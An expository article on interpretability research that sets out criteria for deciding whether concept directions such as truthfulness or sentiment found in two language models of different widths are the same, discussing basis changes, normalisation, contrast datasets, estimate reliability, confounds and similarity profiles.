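# Criteria for identifying the same concept direction in models of different dimension

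## Why directions in two models cannot be compared by their coordinates

In research on language models, a concept direction is a direction in the space of a model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept as a model processes text, and to push the model's output towards or away from it. Once researchers have found a truthfulness direction in one model, they may want to know whether a second model has the same one. If it does, a detector built for one model might work in the other. Claims that separately trained models come to represent the world alike also depend on the answer. Measuring the angle between the two directions cannot settle the question.

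### Hidden states, directions and cosines

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or residual-stream activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the hidden state as the running sum of the token's input vector and everything the model's blocks have added by that layer. The number of entries in the list is the model's width. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a width of 896, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B has a width of 1,536.

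Finding a model's sentiment direction requires a contrast dataset, which pairs texts that express the concept with texts that lack it or express its opposite. Suppose that in an imaginary model of width two, the hidden states at the end of positive restaurant reviews average (3, 1) and those of negative reviews average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the mean difference, (2, 0), which points from negative to positive. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker used a contrast dataset of 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

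A probe is a direction w that detects a concept. Its score is the inner product w·h with the hidden state h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. With w = (1, 0), the typical positive review above scores 3 and the typical negative one scores 1, so a cut-off at 2 separates them. Steering changes the concept by adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. Adding (2, 0) to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), so the later layers continue from a state typical of a positive review. This added vector is a displacement, as is any difference between two hidden states.

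People have meant several things by the claim that a concept is a direction, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three by example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The claim can mean that "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" lie along a common line, that a linear probe can read off the probability that the output will be in French, or that adding a particular vector switches the output from English to French without changing other concepts.

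The usual measure of agreement between two directions u and v is their cosine, the inner product u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, as (1, 0) and (2, 0) do, 0 when they are perpendicular, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are, and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with 1,536 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a value near 0 is expected for unrelated directions.

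### Unequal widths and equal ones

The cosine pairs the entries of two lists by position. A direction has 896 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so 640 entries have no partner and the cosine is undefined. Padding the shorter list with zeros would give an arbitrary number, because nothing makes entry 17 of one model correspond to entry 17 of the other. Width is also partly a choice of representation, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a construction that widens a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, without changing what it computes.

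Comparing coordinates also fails when the two models have the same width. In the two-number model, we can rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and edit the next layer's weights to reverse the rotation before using the state. The edited model gives the same output as the original for every text. But its sentiment direction has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0, so they fail the coordinate test. This works at any even width if we group the coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by 90 degrees. Every vector is then perpendicular to its original, so every concept fails the test.

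The hidden states of a real transformer can be rotated without changing its output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on model compression, proved this for any rotation Q. The proof rotates the table of input vectors, so the hidden state starts out rotated. Every weight matrix that reads from the hidden state first undoes the rotation, so the nonlinear operations inside each block receive the same numbers as before. Every matrix that writes to the hidden state rotates its result, and the output layer undoes the rotation a last time. All blocks add their results to one running sum, so the same Q must be used throughout the network, a constraint that *ARO* (2026) stresses.

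Nobody could detect the change from the outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), a paper on determining whether one model derives from another, points out that such edits can generally go undetected. They also occur in practice. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company learned rotation matrices for compressed versions of its Llama models because rotation evens out extreme values that low-precision arithmetic handles badly.

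Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, measured the effect with a simpler edit, which shuffles the coordinates and flips some signs. Across seven architectures, the output scores moved by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error. In TinyLlama-1.1B, steering directions for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal kept their effects to within 0.00003 when Sweeney applied the same shuffle and sign flips to them. But a direction's ten largest coordinates before the edit had almost no overlap with its ten largest after it.

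The one exception is a model and its fine-tuned descendants, because fine-tuning starts from the model's weights and mostly leaves the axes in place. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B to those of its mathematics-trained descendant by their activations, 96.2% paired with the same coordinate, and for the instruction-tuned version all of them did. A cosine between a base model and its own fine-tune is therefore defensible, but a cosine between models from separate training runs is not, even if the same company made both at the same width. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using each coordinate of one model to predict the same coordinate of the other gave an R² of −0.97, far worse than always guessing the average.

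### Changing the basis of one model

A rotation is a special case of a change of basis, which describes the same hidden states with different axes. Suppose we replace every hidden state h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix. If the later layers use the hidden state only after multiplying it by weight matrices, we can multiply each of those matrices on the right by M⁻¹, and the model's outputs do not change.

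Multiplying every hidden state h by an invertible matrix M changes displacements and probes differently. A displacement d is a difference between two hidden states, and Mh₂ − Mh₁ = M(h₂ − h₁), so d becomes Md. A probe w has to give every text the same score as before, so the new probe w′ must satisfy w′·(Mh) = w·h for all h. The only solution is w′ = M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. Applying the new probe to the new displacement still gives w·d, because M and its inverse cancel.

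The matrix M = diag(2, 1/2) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Suppose the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1 and their score is 1 + 1 = 2. After the change, the displacement is (2, 0.5) and the probe is (0.5, 2). Their score is still 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the model behaves exactly as before. But each vector now has length √4.25, so their cosine is 2/4.25, or about 0.47, which puts them about 62 degrees apart.

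Units of measurement work the same way. If a shop switches from metres to centimetres, the number for a length of cloth becomes 100 times larger and the price per unit becomes 100 times smaller, so the bill stays the same. A displacement is like the length, and a probe is like the price per unit. It would be odd to ask how similar a displacement and a probe are, but it is easy to compare them by accident because software stores both as lists of the same size.

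Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, at widths of two or more, no rule for turning probes into displacements respects every invertible change of basis, except the useless rule that sends every probe to zero. If a change of basis fixes a probe w, it must also fix the displacement that the rule assigns to w. But zero is the only vector fixed by all the changes of basis that fix w, because these changes can stretch and shear the rest of the space. A researcher therefore has to choose a geometry, that is, a definition of length and angle, to convert between probes and displacements.

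Training does not obviously single out one coordinate system. Park and colleagues consider the last step of a language model, in which the probability of each word depends on the inner product between a vector for the text so far and a vector for the word. Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all text vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value for every choice of A and gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine between the original vectors to the cosine between the transformed ones.

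How much stays the same depends on how wide a class of changes one allows. The table follows the audit by Yao and colleagues, with a last column for comparison with a second, unedited model.

| Change made to one model | Score w·d | Angles between its displacements | Lengths | Cosine with a direction in an unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | same | same | same | changes |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | same | same | change | changes |
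| Any invertible matrix | same | change | change | changes |

### What normalisation rules out

The bottom row of the table does not apply to transformers, because a normalisation layer divides the hidden state by its overall size before each block uses it. If it did apply, even the angle between a single model's truthfulness and sentiment directions would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the variety now common in language models (RMSNorm), shows that rescaling the whole input does not change the layer's output. Stretching some coordinates more than others does change it, and Murphy and Brostow (2026) prove in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that no later layer can undo that change.

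When a model normalises its states, the next layer cannot always undo a linear change of coordinates. The matrix diag(2, 1/2) is an example if normalisation rescales every state to length 1. The matrix sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), and normalisation returns both to their original values. A corrective matrix in the next layer would therefore have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, and only the identity matrix does that. But the state (1, 1) normalises to (0.71, 0.71) in the original model and to (0.97, 0.24) in the stretched one, and the identity matrix cannot correct this difference.

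In general, the next layer needs a matrix T such that normalising Mh gives T times the normalised h, for every h. M⁻¹T must then multiply each h by the length of h divided by the length of Mh. A linear map that sends every vector to a multiple of itself must use the same multiple for every vector. So M scales the length of every vector by the same factor, which makes it a rotation combined with uniform scaling (counting mirror images as rotations). All blocks share one running sum, so this restriction applies if the sum is normalised before even one of the places where it is read.

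Normalisation layers complicate this argument but don't overturn it. They usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney shows that with these gains in place, the only rotations that generally still preserve the output are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix restores the other rotations without changing the hidden state or the output. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the entries, which makes the direction (1, 1, …, 1) special. Murphy and Brostow find that this permits one extra kind of change, a shift along that direction, which has no effect on later layers. When Sweeney flipped signs at random in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, without accounting for this direction, output scores moved by more than 100.

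Within one model, then, the function it computes fixes the angles between directions in the hidden state. If its sentiment and politeness directions are 60 degrees apart, they remain so under every permitted change of coordinates. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is also fixed, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so probes and displacements rotate together. This is consistent with the argument of Park and colleagues, which considers the vectors entering the output layer in isolation, with no normalisation in between. It only partly answers their worry, since a well-defined angle can still be a poor measure of how two concepts relate. The result also applies only to the hidden state. Inside an attention head, where the model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors, Yao and colleagues show that stretching the keys and applying the inverse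 stretch to the queries leaves the output unchanged, so cosines among keys have no fixed value.

The normalisation argument does not show that two separately trained models differ only by a rotation, because it concerns re-descriptions of one function, and two such models compute different functions. If the directions for sentiment and politeness are 60 degrees apart in one model and 90 degrees apart in the other, no rotation can map both onto their counterparts. According to Murphy and Brostow, a rotation with uniform scaling relates two sets of vectors if and only if the inner products within one set are proportional to those within the other. Whether real models meet this condition is an empirical question, and in Murphy and Brostow's experiments the models met it approximately.

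### Five criteria and three questions

Two models with no common coordinates can still process the same sentences and score the same words. Every criterion in use relies on these shared inputs or outputs.

- Researchers can extract a direction in each model from the same contrast dataset by the same procedure, and match the two by their origin.
- They can list the cosines between a direction and other concept directions in its own model, and check whether the corresponding list in the other model agrees.
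- They can learn a linear map between the two models' hidden states from shared texts, carry a direction through it, and compare the result with the direction found in the target model itself.
- They can steer each model along its own direction and compare how the scores of a shared set of words change.
- They can compare the texts that activate each direction most strongly, along with the behaviour that steering produces.

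These procedures do not all test the same thing. Two directions have the same concept label if researchers gave them the same name, which can happen just because two datasets were described in the same words. Two directions are the same feature if they respond to the same property of text and influence output in the same way, including on texts where that property and the ones that usually accompany it do not occur together. If one "truthfulness" direction responds to true statements and another responds to an encyclopaedic tone, they share a label and may agree on most test sentences, but they are different features.

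The claim that two models share a mechanism is stronger still, because it requires them to compute and use the feature by corresponding steps. One model might recall a fact and check the statement against it, while another recognises the wording of common falsehoods, and the resulting directions could be hard to tell apart over a wide range of texts. Sadeghi and Becker make this distinction about their own transfer experiments, which they say test what a direction does in the target model but do not establish whether the two representations are identical. The model with the quarter turn has the same label, feature and mechanism as the original, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0.

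## Directions extracted with the same contrast dataset

The simplest way to match directions across models is to extract both with the same procedure. A researcher runs the same contrast texts through models A and B, records the hidden states at comparable layers, and takes the mean difference in each model. The criterion treats the two resulting directions as counterparts. The models can have different widths because no step combines numbers from both.

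Computing the mean difference in activations on the same contrast dataset correctly identifies the same direction after a change of basis within one model, because a mean difference is a displacement and transforms like one. This is not guaranteed across separately trained models. Any two sets of texts have a mean difference in any model, even one that does not represent the concept, so the criterion always gives a match. The match is meaningful only if the texts isolate the concept, each estimate is stable, and each model encodes the concept along one direction.

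In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe at a large enough scale to test all this. They chose 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist, such as compassion and cruelty. Two language models wrote about 2 million stories, 1,000 for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories share a premise and characters but express opposite sides of the pair. The team ran the stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models of similar size (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's gemma-2-9b) and averaged the hidden states over all tokens after the fiftieth.

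These models have 36, 32 and 42 layers, so researchers must also choose which layers to compare. One option is to match layers by relative depth, which *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports with evidence from 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt's neighbours in hidden-state space changed with depth within each model, but were similar at corresponding depths of different models. Another option is to use the layer where detection works best. For Scherbakov and colleagues, those were layers 22, 14 and 22, about 61%, 44% and 52% of the way through their models, so the two rules select different layers. The difference could matter for truthfulness, because Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer and emerge earlier for factual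 tasks than for reasoning tasks.

### Why the antagonist helps define the direction

The direction extracted for a concept depends on what the concept is contrasted with. Suppose a model of width two stores pleasantness in its first coordinate and arousal in its second. Its activations average (1, −1) on calm stories, (1, 1) on excited ones and (−1, −1) on sad ones. Calm minus excited is (0, −2), and calm minus sad is (2, 0). These two directions are perpendicular, though both could be called "the calm direction".

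Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a pair of opposing emotions. They argue that a calm direction measured against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, would largely follow the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and would shift whenever the list of emotions changed. Naming one opposing emotion fixes the comparison and lets the two contrasting stories share everything else. Two published "honesty" vectors, one measured against deception and the other against tactlessness, are therefore not counterparts, even if they come from the same model.

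However, an antagonist need not lie exactly opposite its concept. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) extracted separate directions for "is true" and "is false". Averaged over 16 models, the cosines between them were less negative than −1, the value for exact opposites, and the probe that generalised better gave the less opposed pair. Subtracting the average representation of false statements from that of true ones merges the two directions into one, and two models may merge them in different proportions.

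### How many texts a stable direction needs

A direction can detect a concept well even when a different set of stories would give a substantially different direction. AUROC, the usual measure of detection, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With only 8 stories per side, the typical direction of Scherbakov and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, depending on the model, but two directions from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

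A little geometry accounts for the gap. Write an estimate as d + e, where d is the mean difference that unlimited stories would give and e is the error due to the particular stories. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors tend to be nearly perpendicular to each other and to d, so the cosine between two estimates is about

r = |d|² / (|d|² + |e|²).

At r = 0.43, the error e is longer than d. Detection still works because e is nearly orthogonal to d, so it barely changes the gap between the two groups' average scores and only adds scatter to individual scores. Using 16 times as many stories should divide |e|² by 16 and raise r from 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93, the range the team measured at 128 stories. The instability at 8 stories is therefore what ordinary sampling error would produce. Directions computed from separate halves of the full set, with 500 stories per side in each half,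 had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

Anyone with a contrast dataset can run the same check by splitting it in two, extracting a direction from each half and taking the cosine between them (the split-half agreement). *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports this agreement for sentiment in four models. Each pair consisted of a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic, and each topic was kept within one half so that shared topics could not inflate the result. With about 30 pairs per half, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Classifiers still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language, with 62.5% accuracy in the case where agreement was lowest. If sampling error were the only cause, raising agreement from 0.10 to 0.90 would take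 about 80 times as many pairs.

Unstable estimates make matching directions look different, and Said and colleagues use a standard correction to estimate by how much. If the split-half agreement is r, the direction from the full dataset has a reliability of g = 2r/(1 + r), and two noisy estimates of the same direction should have a cosine of about √(g₁g₂). With agreements of 0.8 and 0.4, the reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.57, and the expected cosine is 0.71. A researcher who expected a value near 1 would wrongly conclude that the directions differ. The formula assumes independent errors, which Said and colleagues warn may not hold for hidden states. Unstable estimates also lower the measured similarity between directions from different models, whatever measure is used.

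Stability also depends mostly on the texts. When Scherbakov and colleagues ranked their 1,036 pairs by how well independent estimates agreed, the rankings in different models had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. Pairs whose two sides use similar words converged more slowly, and truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% in every model. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found the same for steering: a dataset's steering performance in Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with its performance in Qwen-1.5-14b. Equal stability or steering performance in two models is therefore weak evidence that they share a feature, because the dataset may be the reason.

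### Confounds in the texts

Splitting a dataset in half cannot reveal a confound present in both halves. In AfroLlama, one of the models that Said and colleagues tested, the most reproducible Yoruba sentiment direction (with hidden states averaged over all tokens) had an agreement of 0.943 between halves. Its cosine with a direction separating long messages from short ones was 0.997 in absolute value, so it was effectively a length direction. Two models given such texts could both yield length directions, which would match across the models but be mislabeled as sentiment.

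Directions extracted from written contrasts may track vocabulary, so Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well words alone separate the two sides. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached a median AUROC of 0.986 across the 1,036 pairs. Removing 107 common function words barely changed this. The hardest pairs to separate by words included egoism versus altruism (0.719) and truthfulness versus lying (0.834).

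Words alone are enough to separate the stories, but the models' directions may not depend on them. To test this, the team took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", and extracted the Qwen3-8B directions again. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was lower for universalism (0.91) and "utilitarian push" (0.78). Replacing 60 other words instead left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

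The masking result is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on a few dozen keywords, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on vocabulary in general, because masking left thousands of other words unchanged, along with phrasing and style. Another of the team's experiments suggests that style affects the extracted direction. A direction extracted from the stories of one of the two writing models classified the other's stories almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but its cosine with the direction extracted from those other stories was only about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 in the corresponding test with languages.

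Prompt wording can matter far more than this. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Across ten models, two directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different contrasts had a cosine of only 0.37. Each of the 36 contrasts would therefore have passed a split-half check on the tasks, even though they give different directions for evaluation awareness.

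A single wording cannot support a comparison between models, even if every model receives the same text. Researchers have used the detection score of such a direction to test whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Noël also found that word counts separated the texts used for scoring with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël randomly swapped which text in each pair counted as the test, the resulting directions, which carry no information about evaluation, still reached 70% to 116% of previously published scores.

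By contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues found that five prompt formats gave nearly the same directions, with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.98. Each format put the same surrounding text around both stories in a pair, so most of that text's influence cancels in the subtraction, whereas Noël's wordings are themselves the contrast and do not cancel. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompt types that differed in whether they included an answer, instructions or worked examples, and so changed how each pair expressed a behaviour. Vectors made from the same samples with different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, although they steered about equally well on average.

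### Concepts that need more than one direction

A mean difference can be stable under resampling and still be a poor match for the differences between individual text pairs. Suppose half of many text pairs have the difference (1, 3) and the other half (1, −3). The mean is (1, 0) and stays close to that under resampling, but its cosine similarity with each individual difference is only 0.32.

Braun and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to extract steering vectors from 36 datasets about the behaviour of AI assistants. With 200 to 500 samples, repeated estimates of a vector had cosine similarities above 0.99. Yet adding the vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Steering worked best where the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed the same way as their average. Braun (2025) concludes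 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of these experiments, that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Agreement among the individual differences is therefore worth reporting alongside split-half agreement, which can be high in a large sample even when the individual differences agree poorly.

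Some concepts have more than two values. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes the days of the week among its concepts, found that methods using several dimensions consistently captured such concepts better than single directions did. Truthfulness may also involve more than one direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated 14 domain-specific truth directions from a general one, and found that intervening on most of the specific directions made the model more truthful, while intervening on the general one made it less truthful. A dataset that mixes domains gives a blend of such directions, and the blend could differ between two models that have the same directions at different strengths.

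Using the same contrast dataset is least reliable for matching directions when a small model is compared with a large one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable ones represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. The weaker model may have no counterpart, though the subtraction will still produce a vector. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of eight models, gives an example. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the direction detected its target significantly better than directions from shuffled labels, with a score of 0.632, but removing it from the hidden states did not change the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 in a third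 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same method can yield a direction whose removal changes behaviour in one model but not in another.

### Labels that depend on the model

For some concepts, the same texts must be grouped separately for each model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that predicts, before a model starts to answer, whether its answer will be correct. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they subtracted the average hidden state on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it got right. Every model received the same trivia questions, but the groups differed because the models got different questions right.

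The concept "questions this model can answer" has the same definition for every model but can pick out different questions for each. If a researcher sorts the questions separately for models A and B, differences between the two directions may come from the sorting. The researcher can instead use the same groups for both models by sorting the questions according to which ones A answers correctly. The direction in B then represents the information B's hidden states contain about A's knowledge, which is a different concept from B's own ability to answer.

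Models also tend to answer the same questions correctly, which makes false matches likely. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that pairs agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical questions. A direction that tracks how hard a question is for models in general will therefore look like a direction that tracks one model's own knowledge. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's hidden states predicted a model's correctness about as well, in most cases, as probes trained on that model's own hidden states.

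Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. For facts, a model's own hidden states now gave a consistent advantage of around 5%, which suggests a signal specific to that model, but for mathematics they gave none. This restriction is a useful safeguard when matching such directions, because general difficulty cannot explain success on these questions.

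The groups can differ between models in their mix of responses as well as in which questions they contain. When Sadeghi and Becker extracted a direction for "unknown", most of the questions that a model had not answered correctly were ones it had declined to answer (92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma). The two directions therefore came from different proportions of refusals and wrong answers. The models also agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer.

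Texts vary even more when each model writes its own. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instructed a model to show or suppress each of 240 character traits, scored its responses, and averaged the hidden states over the responses. Two models would write different texts under this procedure. If one model acts out "dramatic" with exclamation marks and another with long metaphors, their directions may differ because of the writing, even if both models represent the trait in the same way.

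### The same procedure with different content

A dataset can pass every check above, with thousands of texts, agreement near 1 and labels that don't depend on the model, and still give directions with different content in two models. Suppose its true statements all have an encyclopaedic tone and its false ones a casual tone. If model A represents truth three times as strongly as tone, and model B does the reverse, the mean difference is mostly truth in A and mostly tone in B. Both directions classify new statements from the dataset perfectly. But if a true statement has a casual tone and a false one has an encyclopaedic tone, A's direction scores the true one higher and B's scores the false one higher.

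A shared extraction procedure thus shows only how two directions were obtained. If both directions also detect the concept in new texts, then both models distinguish the two groups of texts somehow. In the terms of the previous section, this justifies giving the directions the same concept label, but it leaves open whether they are the same feature. Successful steering doesn't settle that question either, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically distinct vectors produce the same behaviour.

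Better data can narrow the possibilities. Including true and false statements in both tones removes tone from the mean difference, and using several independent wordings shows which part of a direction does not depend on the wording. In Noël's experiment, only 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all 36 contrasts. But researchers can balance only the confounds they have thought of. Scherbakov and colleagues also report that the cosines among their 1,036 directions are similar across models, which cannot be learned by extracting any one direction.

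## Comparing a direction's relations to other concepts

Researchers who have extracted many directions in each of two models can compare how the models arrange them. They compute the cosine between every pair of directions within each model, then compare the two tables of cosines. Each cosine involves only one model, so the models can have different widths.

### Similarity profiles

Suppose a researcher has directions v₁, …, vₙ for the same n concepts in both models. The similarity profile of concept i in a model is the list of its cosines with the other n − 1 directions in that model:

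pᵢ = (cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) for every j ≠ i).

The match score for concept i is the rank correlation between its profile in A and its profile in B. To get it, the researcher replaces each cosine with its rank within its own list and correlates the ranks. Without ties, the result is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m = n − 1 is the length of each list and δ is the difference between another concept's ranks in the two lists. The score is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

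In an invented example, model A has width two, with directions (1, 0) for warmth, (0.8, 0.6) for politeness, (0, 1) for formality and (−0.6, 0.8) for aloofness. Model B has width three, and its directions for the same concepts are (2, 2, 1), (2, 1, 2), (1, −2, 2) and (−1, −2, 2).

| Pair of concepts | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| warmth, politeness | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| warmth, formality | 0 | 0 |
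| warmth, aloofness | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| politeness, formality | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| politeness, aloofness | 0 | 0 |
| formality, aloofness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Warmth's profile is (0.80, 0, −0.60) in A and (0.89, 0, −0.44) in B. Politeness comes first, formality second and aloofness last in both, so the score is 1, as it is for the other three concepts. If formality had come before politeness in B, the rank differences would have been 1, 1 and 0, giving a score of 0.5. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it does not reflect the change in the angle between warmth and aloofness, which is 127 degrees in A and 116 degrees in B.

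### The philosophical dispute over spaces of different dimension

Philosophers argued about this comparison before modern language models existed. Paul Churchland defended a "state-space" account of meaning, in which concepts are positions in a neural network's activation space and nearby concepts have similar meanings. In *Neurosemantics* (2007), he describes concepts more broadly as functionally important points, regions or trajectories in such spaces.

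Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions can be close only if they lie in the same space. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same thing for both of them, and explaining sameness of meaning was the original problem. Their 1999 paper, *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, gives the example of someone who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and someone else who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. According to Fodor and Lepore, similarity between concepts in two such spaces is undefined.

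In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; longer version 2000), Laakso and Cottrell proposed a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. They treated points in the two spaces as representing the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to other points in their own space. They gave two networks the same inputs, listed the distances between every pair of activation vectors in each, and correlated the two lists. Their networks sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of the light at different wavelengths. The average correlation between networks with 3 to 10 hidden units (the equivalent of width) was 0.934.

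Fodor and Lepore rejected this answer because the dimensions of a neural network are neurons, not properties that a thinker attributes to things. Inferring similar content from similar neural geometry requires an argument that preserving the geometry preserves the content. They also doubted that agreement on some dimensions carries over to a larger space. Suppose one person's concept of a rock depends only on hardness, colour and weight. Another person's concept matches on all three but also includes animacy, and that person rates rocks as more animate than turtles. It would be strange to call the two concepts similar.

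The rock example also shows a limit of similarity profiles, which cover only the concepts on the researcher's list. Two warmth directions with the same cosines to politeness, formality and aloofness may differ in their cosine to sarcasm. Matching cosines on a longer list would rule out more such differences, but would still not show that the two directions have the same function. Fodor and Lepore note that a pattern of activity that triggers flight in a small brain may do something else when the same neurons are part of a larger one, because its effect depends on what those neurons connect to. Similarly, a profile leaves out what a model's later layers do with the direction.

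### From brain recordings to anchor inputs

In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced neuroscientists to a similar comparison, called representational similarity analysis. According to a guide from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, the researcher compares the response patterns for each pair of stimuli and enters their dissimilarity in a table. The researcher can then correlate the table for a brain region with the table for an artificial network without pairing neurons with artificial units.

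Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, used such relations as coordinates. They replaced each input's activation vector with a list of its cosines to the activation vectors of a fixed set of anchor inputs. Two networks with the same anchors then produce lists of the same length whose entries correspond, which let them join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training. A similarity profile applies the same idea to a concept direction, with the other concept directions as anchors.

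### The geometry of 1,036 concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues compared the profiles of their 1,036 story-based directions in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. Each model gives 536,130 distinct cosines. The median rank correlation between a concept's profiles in two models was 0.987, averaged over the three pairs of models, and nine in ten concepts scored above 0.967. "Setting boundaries" and "active listening" scored above 0.994. Procedural concepts scored lower, with 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution" and 0.896 for "working backward from the goal".

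The team also identified the main axes, or modes, along which the directions in each model vary. In Qwen3-8B, six modes accounted for 64% of the total squared length of the directions (each scaled to length 1). The strongest runs from unpleasant to pleasant, with breaking trust near one end and earning it near the other. The next five concern order, authenticity, self-expansion, epistemic humility and traditionalism. A mode lies in one model's hidden-state space, but it has a loading for each concept, which measures how strongly that concept's direction lies along it. Scherbakov and colleagues correlated these lists of 1,036 loadings across models. Each of Qwen's six leading modes matched its counterpart in the other two models, in the same order, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.99.

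Product reviews, a source separate from the stories, gave some support for interpreting the first mode as pleasantness. The difference between five-star and one-star Amazon reviews had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept direction, which nearly coincides with that mode. This cosine is far above chance, but clearly too low for the two to be the same direction.

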